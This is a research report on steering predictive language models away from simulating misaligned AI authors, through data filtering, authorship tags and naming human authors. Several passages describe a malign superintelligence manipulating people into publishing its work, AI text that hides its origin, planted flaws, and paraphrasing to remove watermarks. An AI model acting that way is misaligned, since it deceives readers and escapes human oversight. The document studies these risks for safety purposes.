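*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes Nemotron-CC, a public collection of 6.3 trillion tokens. AI systems produced 1.9 trillion of these, or 30%, by rephrasing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rephrasing pages, such as turning them into tutorials. One of its set-ups produced more than ten million documents.

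Other developers have AI write longer works. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes 32 billion tokens of AI-generated textbooks, made for a training stage after the main one. The small mathematics model in *Limite 1B* (2026) was trained on a mixture that was 19% AI-written material in the style of textbooks and lecture notes. Another 46% was problems and solutions, some written by people and some by AI, so AI wrote at least 19% of the mixture and possibly much more.

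In the invented example, an AI-written share of 30% would give a 66% probability of an AI author, compared with 59% for the web as a whole. This probably overstates the effect of pages rephrased by AI, since their ideas are still human and a good predictor would learn to recognise such pages. AI-written textbooks and solutions are more worrying because the AI also decides what to explain and how to solve the problem.

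Using synthetic data also conflicts with the hope that the model will learn a rule against AI authors, because the developer has deliberately put AI writing in its training data. Documents about well-behaved AI can make predicted AIs more benign, but they create the same conflict when language models write them, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A developer who wanted both protections would have to pay people to write these documents.

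Some developers try to exclude AI-written text, as Microsoft AI did for MAI-Thinking-1. Too little is public about the leading models' training data to say how often their developers include or exclude such text.

### Whether the model would learn the intended rule

Hubinger and colleagues raise three objections to their own idea. The first is that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the data, and they think a model would then be very unlikely to learn it. Even if only 0.01% of documents were AI-written, two monthly crawls the size of those in FineWeb would contain about 44,000 of them.

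An ideal predictor would learn from leaked AI documents that AI text exists but is rare. Training puts little pressure on a real model to get the rate right, though. If the model assigns AI documents a probability of one in a million when the true rate is one in 10,000, its loss rises by less than 0.0004 per document, spread over hundreds of tokens. A few leaks might therefore leave a real model close to the intended rule, although nobody has tested this.

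For requests within human ability, a low rate of AI-written text is nearly as good as none, as the table on filtering shows. But a low rate gives no protection when a request exceeds human ability, because only an AI could then be the author. Only the strict rule would help with those requests, and the model would have to keep applying it however strange the alternatives became.

The second objection is that developers don't control which rule a model learns from clean data. A model trained on text from before 2022 might learn that its camera never records AI-written text. It might equally learn that its camera stopped in 2022, and predict AI text in any document with a later date. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. A model trained on filtered data might instead learn that its camera excludes text that looks AI-written. Given a request for superhuman work, it would then predict an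 AI that writes like a human, which is harder for readers to notice.

Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic, and its answers suggest how confused a model can be about its camera, the process that collects its data. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, as if it had learned when its data ended. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years that had none. Better models presumably handle dates more consistently, but these results give little reason to trust that a model will learn one particular rule.

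Their third objection, which they consider perhaps the most serious, is that a malign superintelligence could influence readers by manipulating humans into writing what it wants. The camera would record only human writing, and the rule would still hold.

This also happens without any manipulation, as when a mathematician writes up a theorem that an AI proved. If a predictor is certain that only people write the text in its data, the best explanation for a superhuman paper may be that a person is publishing an AI's work. The rule then changes only the byline and style, and the ideas still come from the AI. A filter would have to remove such papers too. This may be possible, since the best model in Desai and colleagues' tests could nearly always recognise an AI's ideas in human wording. But running such a model over trillions of tokens would be extremely expensive.

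Some AI authors are less likely if they need a human to publish their work. If only one misaligned AI in ten could get a person to do this, the odds of such an author would fall by a factor of ten. The reduction is meaningful for AIs of modest ability but almost zero for a superintelligence that can persuade anyone.

A date cut-off handles this objection better than a filter does. In 2019 no AI could supply the ideas for an outstanding paper, so humans had no such ideas to pass on, and a hidden superintelligence was less plausible than it is now. A filter removes AI-written text from 2026 data, but a good predictor will still infer from the remaining human text that AI already does some of the thinking.

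## Tagging training documents with source, date and author

Filtering throws away useful text and still lets some AI writing through. A developer could instead keep all the text and attach a metadata tag to each document giving its source, date and author. A user could then specify a human author in the prompt's tag, or leave the tag blank and have the model fill it in, which would show what sort of author the model is predicting.

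Hubinger and colleagues first propose tags to solve a problem with dates. If a prompt just mentions 2030 and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the model may predict a present-day post that pretends to be from the future, or a parody on another site. If every training document has a tag with its true address and date, the same information in a tag is much better evidence of where and when the text was published. The developer adds the tag, so it doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the page.

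### Tags at random points in the text

Hubinger and colleagues credit their preferred design to the researchers Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The developer inserts a block with the document's address and date at random points in the text, with the two fields in random order. Special markers open and close the block. The design has no field for the writer, but a developer could easily add one. A page from an invented museum might then look like this:

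> The harbour wall at Tidemouth is older than the town. START OF TAG site: Tidemouth Museum; writer: person; date: 4 May 2019 END OF TAG Last summer, divers found Roman mortar at its foot.

The model learns to predict the whole document, including the tag. Predicting text that follows the tag teaches it what a given source contains, such as what people write on museum websites, or P(text | tag). Predicting the tag from the text before it teaches the model to infer the source, or P(tag | text). The model would learn only the first skill if tags always came at the start, and only the second if they always came at the end.

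The user can condition on a human author by starting the prompt with a tag that contains "writer: person". The user can also check which author the model predicts for any text by adding the opening marker and "writer:", then comparing the probabilities of "person" and "AI". If the model assigns 59% to "AI" for a prompt for outstanding research, the user can ask for something more modest and check again before generating anything.

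Putting the fields in random order lets the user ask for any of them first. If the user fills in a date of 2019 and then asks for the author, the model should give almost no probability to an AI author. If the user asks for the author first, the model has to allow for every possible date.

If the prompt starts with "writer: person", the model's later predictions of the writer are unreliable, because tags on the same training document always agree and the model can copy the first one. The user would have to remove that tag and have the model predict the writer again. Even then, a high probability of "AI" wouldn't prove that the first tag had failed. In the invented example about quality, 59% is the correct estimate for an untagged text known only to score above 3, even if a person wrote it. Generating many texts and keeping those that seem human-written may also select AI text that hides its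 origin well.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to insert blocks of text into a training document without affecting the rest of it. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on documents containing added reflections, each marked as the assistant's. They prevented the text after a reflection from drawing on it, and numbered the later tokens as if the reflection weren't there. A developer could use the same technique to teach a model to fill in tags. But a tag works as a condition only if later text can draw on it, so at least some documents would need tags inserted as ordinary text.

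### What tags have done in training

Developers used tags well before anyone proposed them for this purpose. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model. Its makers put "control codes", such as the source of a document, before the training text, and users could choose a code to control what the model wrote. Later researchers tried dates, languages and scores for how much people would like a text. Others put an identifier after each document so that a model could name the source of its knowledge.

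To train models more efficiently, Gao and colleagues put the domain name of each web page before its text for the first 90% of training, then used ordinary text for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the tags reduced the data needed by a third. They ran each experiment only once, but found gains with models of four sizes and with three collections of text.

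The researchers then chose a domain for the prompt. The table shows the tagged model's scores on four tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. Fact Monster is a trivia website, and 4chan is a forum known for offensive posts.

| Domain in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
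| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The tagged model produced toxic text several times less often with Wikipedia's domain in the prompt than an ordinary model did with no domain. Adding a made-up domain suited to each of the ten tests raised the tagged model's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a tag for a document's source. It also supports a worry about demanding prompts, since a tag can change the quality of answers as well as their style. If the tag "writer: AI" were associated with better work in the training data, users would have a reason to choose it.

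Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string and got the same average score. This suggests that a tag can help in training even if its name is meaningless. The model only needs to learn which documents belong together, so even a random code for human writing might work. But a user couldn't invent a new code at the prompt, because the model wouldn't have learned to associate it with any documents.

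Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of tag by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only full web addresses sped up training. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. The gain was about one percentage point on tests with five worked examples in the prompt, and nearly disappeared without the examples. Adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method and found no improvement over ordinary training, perhaps because their data and tests were different from Gao's.

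Tags for topic and format didn't speed up training but did help with steering. Fan and colleagues could strengthen a tag's effect by adjusting the score the model gives each possible next token:

adjusted score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag).

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and higher values exaggerate the effect of the tag. GPT-4o graded the model's continuations of 50 health prompts. The average grade out of ten was 8.0 without a tag, 8.3 with a health tag, and 9.1 with the health tag and γ at 1.5. With a fashion blog tag and γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

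Exaggerating the effect of a tag for human writers could be a mistake. Fan and colleagues point out that the adjusted scores no longer give a faithful probability distribution. The model might produce text full of whatever distinguishes people from AIs, such as spelling mistakes, rather than an estimate of what any person would write.

### More detailed tags, and tags at the end

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up to test more detailed tags. They also tried putting tags after the text, where the model had to learn to predict them. The table gives average scores on nine tests with five worked examples. The ordinary model scored 46.7%.

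| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, finer scale | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3% | 47.3% |

When tags came before the text, more detailed ones generally worked better. With the most useful tags placed after the text, the model matched the ordinary model's performance using about 20% less data. A tag with only the values "person" and "AI" is very coarse, so these results give little reason to expect it to speed up training. It could still help with steering, as the 576 topic and format labels did in the earlier study.

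Fan and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity contained information about who wrote a text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify which of 13 writers wrote each of 2,157 Guardian articles. The probes were least accurate on the ordinary model and most accurate on models trained with web addresses or detailed topic tags. So tagging pages by source can improve how well a model represents writing style, even if the tags don't include the author. All 13 writers were human, though, and a probe's success doesn't mean that the model uses the information in its predictions.

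Developers of large models use tags too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents start with their content type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict these tags for about 3.8 trillion tokens of training. Its developers then kept the tags but excluded them from the loss. Because the tags come before the text, predicting them teaches a model how common each source is, but not how to recognise a source from its writing.

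A tag in the prompt can also affect a model that has never seen tags in training. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without tags for web address, country and continent. They asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They paired each question with two countries and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both.

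When the prompt included the country, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without tags succeeded on 21.4% of the pairs, and the one trained with tags succeeded on 24.1%. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Most of the effect therefore came from including the country in the prompt rather than from training with tags. But a model can understand a country's name without having learned a tag. It is less clear that a model trained without tags would treat "writer: person" as reliable evidence about who wrote a text.

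### When tags make a model worse

A model that relies on tags may learn less about recognising sources without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated each sequence of symbols using one of two sets of rules at each of five levels, giving 32 possible grammars. A full tag named the choice at every level. One model saw these tags on half its training sequences, and another saw none.

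The researchers then gave both models the start of a sequence without a tag and had them complete it. Given five symbols, the untagged model produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time and the tagged model never did. Given 25 symbols, the untagged model succeeded 82% of the time and the tagged model 83%. Probes showed that after five symbols, the tagged model's internal activity contained almost no information about the full grammar, but the gap between the models largely disappeared by 50 or 100 symbols.

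This could be a serious problem for anyone reading out the predicted author from a short prompt, such as a title and a sentence of praise. The model might rely on a tag to identify the author and guess poorly without one. This may also explain why the Guardian test gave a better result, since its probes used the first 100 tokens of each article. However, Higuchi and colleagues excluded the tags from the loss, so their models were never trained to predict them. McDonell and Reynolds's design trains a model to predict the tags at every point in a document, which should help with short texts, although nobody has tested it this way.

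Training a model to predict the tags may slightly hurt its performance. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that including the tags in the loss slightly lowered test scores, so they excluded them from it. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put tags after the text, included them in the loss, and found gains instead.

Models that always see tags in training also do badly without them. When Gao and colleagues put a domain before every document throughout training, the average score without domains fell to 50.3%, more than 5 points below the ordinary model. They therefore end training with a phase of untagged text. Mixing in 10% untagged text throughout training worked almost as well, scoring 56.4% compared with 56.7% for the final untagged phase.

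Gao and colleagues ran all their steering tests after an untagged final phase, so such a phase doesn't stop a model from using tags. But the model could get worse at identifying the author by filling in tags, because it never practises this during that phase. The final part of training also often has a large effect on behaviour, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about AI. Some developers add AI-written textbooks in this phase, and these would be untagged. For authorship, it therefore seems safer to keep tagging documents until the end of training, leaving tags off a tenth of them throughout. Later training as an assistant could still weaken the tags, which Gao and colleagues didn't study.

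### Where honest tags could come from

A web page's address and crawl date take almost no work to record, but its author is much harder to identify. Developers can most easily tag AI-written documents correctly when they generated the documents themselves. For example, AI systems rephrased 30% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, and its makers know which ones. AI companies could also keep fingerprints of their models' output and look for matches in the web pages they collect, though this would raise privacy problems and miss anything that users had edited.

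Old text is the easiest to tag as human. Nearly everything in a web snapshot from before ChatGPT was written by people, so a 2019 date in a tag is good evidence of a human author. But if the developer used "writer: person" only for old documents, the model might learn that the tag means "old". Its predictions for a new paper with a human author would then depend on how it generalized to the tag paired with a recent date, which it had never seen. The developer would need at least some recent documents with reliable evidence of human authorship.

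Publishers could supply some of that evidence. They know who submitted a text, and might have drafts, editing histories or signed statements about AI use. A historian's handwritten notes and a long series of drafts would be quite convincing, but an author's word alone isn't. Newspapers rarely disclose AI use, so a missing disclosure is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

AI companies can make their models' text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the model's choice of words. Suppose a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, with a new split for every token, and the model chooses from the favoured half 65% of the time. In 200 tokens, about 130 will come from the favoured half, compared with about 100 in a person's text. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach 130 by chance.

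A missing watermark is much weaker evidence of a human author. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can generate text without one. If AI wrote 24% of pages and half of those had a readable watermark, AI would still have written 13.6% of the unmarked pages. In the example about quality, if the predictor were asked for an unmarked text that scores above 3, the chance of an AI author would still be 42%.

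Detectors can suggest tags for everything else, but some of those tags would be wrong. If a developer tagged every unflagged page "person", the share of AI text among those pages would be the same as the share left after filtering with that detector. But the developer can also tag pages "unknown", so a stricter standard for "person" makes that tag more reliable without removing anything from the training data, whereas a stricter filter always removes text.

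The developer must also decide what "writer" means. If AI edited parts of 87% of recent astronomy papers, as Saad and Ting estimate, neither "person" nor "AI" describes most of them. For addressing the risk from misaligned authors, a field for who supplied the ideas would be more useful than one for who wrote the words, but harder to fill in honestly.

### What wrong tags do

Suppose the developer has tagged some AI-written documents as human. The prior odds of an AI author for a prompt with the human tag then depend on the fraction of human-tagged documents that AIs wrote. The table applies the likelihood ratios from the quality example to these odds. In the last column, AI work is worse on average but more varied, with a mean score of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

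| AI share of documents tagged "person" | Score above 3 | Score above 5 | Score above 5, more varied AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 11% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 4% |

A few wrong tags do little harm if the request is modest. As the request becomes more demanding, a wrong tag becomes a better explanation for the text than an extraordinary human author. If the request is for work beyond any human's ability, tagging, like filtering, gives no protection even if very few tags are wrong.

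The table also assumes that wrong tags are equally common on good and bad AI text. They would probably be more common on the best AI text, because detectors are weakest on text from new models. Tagging has the same limit as filtering, in that text correctly tagged as written by a person can still contain an AI's ideas.

Deliberately false tags could be worse than accidental ones. A developer might be tempted to tag AI-written textbooks as human to make a model sound more natural. The model could then learn that polished explanations with a human tag often come from an AI, the kind of author the user is trying to avoid. For the same reason, developers would need to tag synthetic news stories about well-behaved AIs as synthetic.

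Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to making every training tag as accurate as they can, and to making that accuracy as obvious to the model as possible. A prompt for a human-written paper from 2030 contains a tag that no real document has yet, and such a tag could be false. If the model predicts that developers will mislabel documents in the future, it may predict an AI author despite the human tag. A public commitment and a good record of keeping it would be evidence against mislabeling, since reports of both could appear in the training data.

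Users would still put false tags in prompts, such as a 2030 date for a paper that doesn't exist yet. Hubinger and colleagues think this is fine as long as false tags never appear in training, because the model should learn how the developer collects and tags training documents, and users' prompts are not part of that process. They acknowledge that a model might instead learn to predict any text that looks like its training data, including prompts. False tags in prompts could then matter too.

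Prompts can also end up in the training data if people post them online, so developers would need to remove prompts with invented tags from later training data. They should also reserve the opening and closing markers, so that a web page can't create a tag by copying the words. Gao and colleagues wrote their tags as ordinary text, which any page could imitate, whereas both studies led by Fan used special tokens.

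### Testing a tag for human authorship

These experiments show that models can use tags for sources, topics and countries, so models could plausibly use a tag for human or AI authorship too. But none of the experiments included an authorship tag or tested what one does when a prompt asks for unusually good work. A human tag on superhuman research also conflicts with the text it labels, whereas most web addresses are compatible with the text that follows them.

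A direct test could use student essays. Researchers would collect essays by people and by AI systems, from the same years and on the same subjects, and have experts grade them. They would select essays so that AI had written most of the ones with high grades and all of the ones with the highest grades. They would also add a harmless false claim to every AI essay, such as the wrong date for a minor battle, and make sure the human essays gave the right date.

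They would then train several models on ordinary text mixed with these essays. One would train without authorship tags, one with correct tags at random points, and others with the wrong tag on 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the AI essays. In another pair, one model would train without tags in the final phase, while the other would train with tags until the end.

After training, the researchers would request essays with steadily higher grades, using a human tag, an AI tag or no tag, and count how often the false date appeared. If the date stayed rare with the human tag at every grade, the tag would be excluding the AI's content as well as its style. If the date became common at the highest grades, the model would be predicting an AI author despite the human tag. A drop in quality would mean that the model had kept predicting a human author and no longer matched the requested grade.

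To test the readout, the researchers would give the models essays held back from training and ask them to predict the author after each paragraph. For highly graded essays, they could compare the models' probability of an AI author with the true share of essays at that grade written by AI. Running the same test on the models' own essays would show whether the models drift towards an AI author as they write.

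Except for Step 3.5 Flash, the models in the tagging studies had at most 8 billion parameters, so a university group could afford a small version of this experiment. A small model might not be able to write an essay that deserves the highest grade, but the false date would still show which author it was imitating.

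## Naming human authors and trusted institutions in the prompt

Tags work best in a model trained with them, and few users can train their own model. But anyone can start a prompt with the name of a person or institution that has a record of good human work. A typed name is weaker evidence than a tag, because anyone can put any name on a page.

### "ARC Technical Report"

When Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote only generalities. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the group behind *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This time the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and said it covered the current state of the problem, principles and strategies for designing AI systems, and implications for further research.

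The heading changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the new text promises a solution without giving one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they got a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The heading names a genre as well as an institution. Technical reports usually present results no matter who publishes them, so the words "Technical Report" might have had the same effect without ARC. Trying the title with the genre alone, with ARC alone and with an invented institute would settle this.

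Each output came from the researchers' first attempt with that prompt. An earlier draft of their paper included an example with a future date in place of ARC's name, but they dropped it after further tests left them unsure that the date had any effect.

The ARC heading did not seem to work on davinci, a base model. At a temperature of zero, davinci mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised text, so the failure may have had little to do with the name. Given only the title, its output said that a full solution "would require a lot of work", so it didn't predict a document containing one either. The only success therefore came from a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which may have treated the heading as a request for a technical report.

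### What a name does to the odds

Adding a name to the prompt changes both parts of the odds formula. The prior odds now depend on what share of the texts carrying that name were written by an AI, which is usually much smaller than the share for all texts. The likelihood ratio compares AI writing with the work of one author instead of with human writing in general.

Suppose a researcher's papers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, on the scale where human texts in general have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her typical paper is better than about 98% of human texts. Suppose also that AI wrote 1% of the texts that carry her name, and that AI texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, as before.

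| Score the prompt requires | AI author, no name in the prompt | AI author, her name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Above 3 | 59% | 0.3% |
| Above 4 | 70% | 7% |
| Above 5 | 79% | 97% |

Naming her makes an AI author very unlikely when the requested work is within her range. But a score of 5 is six standard deviations above her average, and for that request naming her is worse than naming no one. An unnamed author could be any human, including an unknown genius, but her name gives the predictor a rough estimate of the human author's ability, so an AI becomes the more likely explanation even if its prior probability is only 1%.

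Real careers contain more surprises than a bell curve predicts, so 97% is probably too high. But whatever the exact curve, naming a person in the prompt protects against predicting a misaligned AI author only if that person could plausibly fulfil the request.

An institution can produce a wider range of work than one person because it employs many people and can hire better ones, so a prompt that names an institution can ask for more ambitious text. But an institution's name is less reliable evidence of human work, since its staff can start using AI. Naming a university or government agency helps because AI text is rarer on .edu and .gov sites. Naming an AI company could easily make an AI author more likely, because much of the company's best future research may come from its own models.

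### Crediting people with work beyond them

An AI author is only one explanation for a paper that seems beyond the abilities of the person who signed it. The paper might be a joke. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' Day post. Someone might also have forged the signature, or the named person might have had help from an AI.

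Suppose a prompt credits a well-known researcher with solving alignment this year. Before seeing the prompt, the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to her solving it without AI, 1 in 10,000 to her signing an AI's solution, and 1 in 1,000 to the document being fiction or parody. Given the prompt, fiction is 90% likely, an AI's solution 9%, and her own just under 1%. The user then adds news reports and technical reviews that make fiction a thousand times less likely. The AI's solution rises to 90% and her own to 9%. Evidence that the paper is genuine mostly raises the probability of the AI's solution, because that was ten times as likely as her own from the start.

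The predictor might also recognise the text as a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to become more likely as the described events become less plausible, particularly since training data contain examples of prompts and their outputs. A famous name above an extravagant title is the kind of thing people type into chatbots. If the predictor treats the text as part of a collection of prompts, it will probably continue with either more of the prompt or a chatbot's reply. The reply would have an AI author, so including the name would have made an AI author more likely.

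When a model predicts a particular person, the predicted person might conclude that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might work out from the questions that his answers are steering a real company, and so suspect that he is simulated. Nobody knows how he would react. A model might leave such suspicions out of its prediction, but the researchers think this could make the prediction less accurate. They recommend prompts that would seem normal to the person receiving them. A request for comments on a draft would seem much more normal to a researcher than an urgent request to save the world.

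### How well models reproduce a particular person

Naming a human author in the prompt helps only if the model can predict what that person would write. Researchers have tested whether models can reproduce people's style and opinions, which is easier than predicting their next discovery.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether leading models could imitate an ordinary person's style from a few writing samples and a summary of what the new text should contain, without a description of the style. Two programs that judge authorship assessed whether the same person could have written the result, and the models struggled. Famous writers are easier to imitate in one respect, because models are trained on far more of their work. But a prompt alone may not be enough even for them, since in the earlier experiment with acclaimed authors, experts preferred the imitations only after the models had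 further training.

Models do better with opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built individual simulations of more than 1,000 real American adults. They recruited people through an online panel, with quotas to match the population, and an AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours. The participants also answered surveys and took part in behavioural experiments. Two weeks later they answered again, which showed how consistent their answers were over time.

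According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), interview-based simulations of 1,052 people reproduced their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. So if people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, the simulations get 68% of them right.

That is impressive, but most survey questions offer only a few possible answers, whereas writing a research paper requires thousands of choices. The simulations were also based on two-hour interviews. For a prolific researcher, the training data may contain much more material than that, but little of it may concern the problem the user wants to solve.

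Short descriptions produce cruder imitations. *Conditional Endorsement* cites studies in which simulated survey answers were less varied and less stable than real ones, and in which models asked to speak as members of a group misrepresented the group and made its members too alike. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) mentions similar work on distorted opinions and exaggerated effects. Its own system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, with an unchanged answer counted as half right. A model might likewise turn a named scientist into a caricature who repeats her best-known opinions and never changes her mind, which would be fairly safe but not very useful for research.

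There is less reason to expect a label such as "expert" to improve accuracy by itself. In the closest result, Gao and colleagues found that putting a suitable web address in the prompt barely helped the base model they trained without addresses. A claim of expertise in the prompt probably helps when it clarifies what kind of answer the user wants, and probably does little when the question already makes that clear.

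Recognising an author seems to be easier for models than writing as one, as Claude Fable 5.2's success at identifying who wrote anonymous peer reviews suggests. If a model can recognise a person's writing but imitates it badly, it may detect that its own continuation doesn't fit the name in the prompt. It would then predict the rest of the document as the work of an imitator, possibly an AI. This is only a possibility for a base model, because Fable is a trained assistant and was answering a direct question. A user could reduce the risk by including a long passage of the person's real writing and asking for a short continuation.

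Even a perfect imitation of someone's existing work would not be enough, because the user wants something new. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish prediction from imitation. They see no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to surpass them. But a predictor could in principle write what a person would produce after another year of work, or predict a researcher more able than any in its data. Neither *Catch Me If You Can?* nor Park and colleagues' study tested this.

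### Whose ideas a signed paper contains

For most of history, a scientist's name on a paper meant that a human had the ideas. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), shows how quickly this has changed. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a randomized method that took time proportional to the size of the network, and a very slightly slower one without randomness. The new paper matches the faster time without randomness.

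In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and says his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. He also quotes the paper's explanation that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

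A predictor that saw only the title and the three names could easily take this for human work. The authors disclosed what the AI did, which few scientists do.

Companies can also recruit human authors. Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* describes how an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for faster algorithms for two famous problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Anthropic offered Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams compensation to write up and announce the result. Aaronson worries that this lets a private company choose which mathematicians become "emissaries of the AI".

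OpenAI took the opposite approach that month, releasing 372 results from an internal model and leaving outsiders to interpret them. Moshkovitz studied the proof of one, the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on since about 2009, and gave talks explaining the AI's central construction in her own words. A predictor prompted with the opening of such a talk could correctly predict Moshkovitz's words and still have to invent ideas that came from an AI.

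Mathematicians have started to state when a proof is human. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The same day, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same result and described it as "all human, with no AI", a label nobody would have needed to add in 2020.

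Even that description may not stay accurate. The draft is 940 pages long, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. Vakil had invited people to fill any small gaps. If they use AI to do it, a later version could carry the same name but no longer be entirely human work.

These examples come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI has advanced unusually fast. OpenAI's model solved nearly a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried. If a paper from late 2026 settles a famous problem in these fields, a good predictor should now think it quite likely that an AI had the main idea, even if the paper's named authors are eminent. If AI supplied the main idea for half of such papers, the predictor would start from even odds. A person's name is still better evidence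 of a human source for a modest paper, or for work that depends on the author's own experience.

A human author's name can still reduce the danger when the ideas came from an AI. Khanna and his colleagues checked their proof before publishing it, and a predictor should predict fewer errors and planted flaws in papers by careful people. This protection is strong in mathematics, where an expert can check each step, but much weaker in alignment research, where flaws are harder to find.

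### Authors who stopped writing before 2022

A user could name someone who died or stopped publishing before 2022, since that person's real work can hardly contain ideas from a modern chatbot. Suppose AI wrote only 0.01% of the texts from the researcher's working life that carry her name. In the earlier example, the chance that an AI wrote a text scoring above 4 then falls from 7% to less than 0.1%. For a text scoring above 5, it falls from 97% to 26%, which is still high because that score is so far beyond her ability. The remaining risk would be smaller if the predictor also accounted for how badly AI wrote in those years, but a forger or a novelist would then become the more likely author.

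The prompt has to fit the period in which its named author worked. Alan Turing died in 1954, so a paper by him on aligning language models must be a joke, a story or an AI's impersonation. A lost 1951 manuscript on how a machine might learn from a teacher would be much more believable, but also much less useful, because Turing could not have known about the systems that researchers now want to make safe. A researcher who left the field in 2021 is a better choice, although their work would still predate ChatGPT.

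People often ask chatbots to write as Shakespeare or Einstein, so recent web pages probably contain many AI texts under those names. Obscure authors have few imitators, but the model also has less of their writing to learn from, and *Catch Me If You Can?* suggests that models imitate ordinary people poorly. The best authors to name may be specialists who wrote a great deal but are little known outside their field.

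Naming a human author works less well with a model trained on recent data. Those data include the author's death, so the model may well treat an unknown paper under that name as a modern fabrication. A model whose data end before 2022 has no information about later years, but it already predicts human authors, so the name adds less.

### A researcher's best days

Hubinger and colleagues also propose naming a researcher to get work within that person's ability. A model could predict one researcher who is in a good mood and has slept well. They point out that a researcher's best and worst days differ greatly, so the predicted version could be much more productive than the real person. It could suggest research directions, design experiments, criticise arguments and write code. They think a long run of someone's best research days could be extremely helpful.

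The example with the invented researcher shows why this is attractive. If each score measures one day's work and the prompt asks for work from her best 5% of days, her average score rises from 2 to about 3, while the chance of an AI author is about 0.2%. The user gains a lot of quality at very little risk because the researcher does have such days.

Asking for many good days in a row is riskier. If good days came independently, ten in a row would have a probability of about one in ten trillion, and the predictor would give more weight to other explanations for the text. But good days tend to cluster, and a prompt could make a productive run unsurprising by mentioning a quiet month without teaching.

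A day's research also requires reasoning, which a language model usually has to write out step by step. Hubinger and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps partly because it leads the model to predict a good reasoner. As AIs become better reasoners than people, written reasoning could make the model more likely to predict an AI author, so the prompt has to establish that the named person wrote both the reasoning and the final answer.

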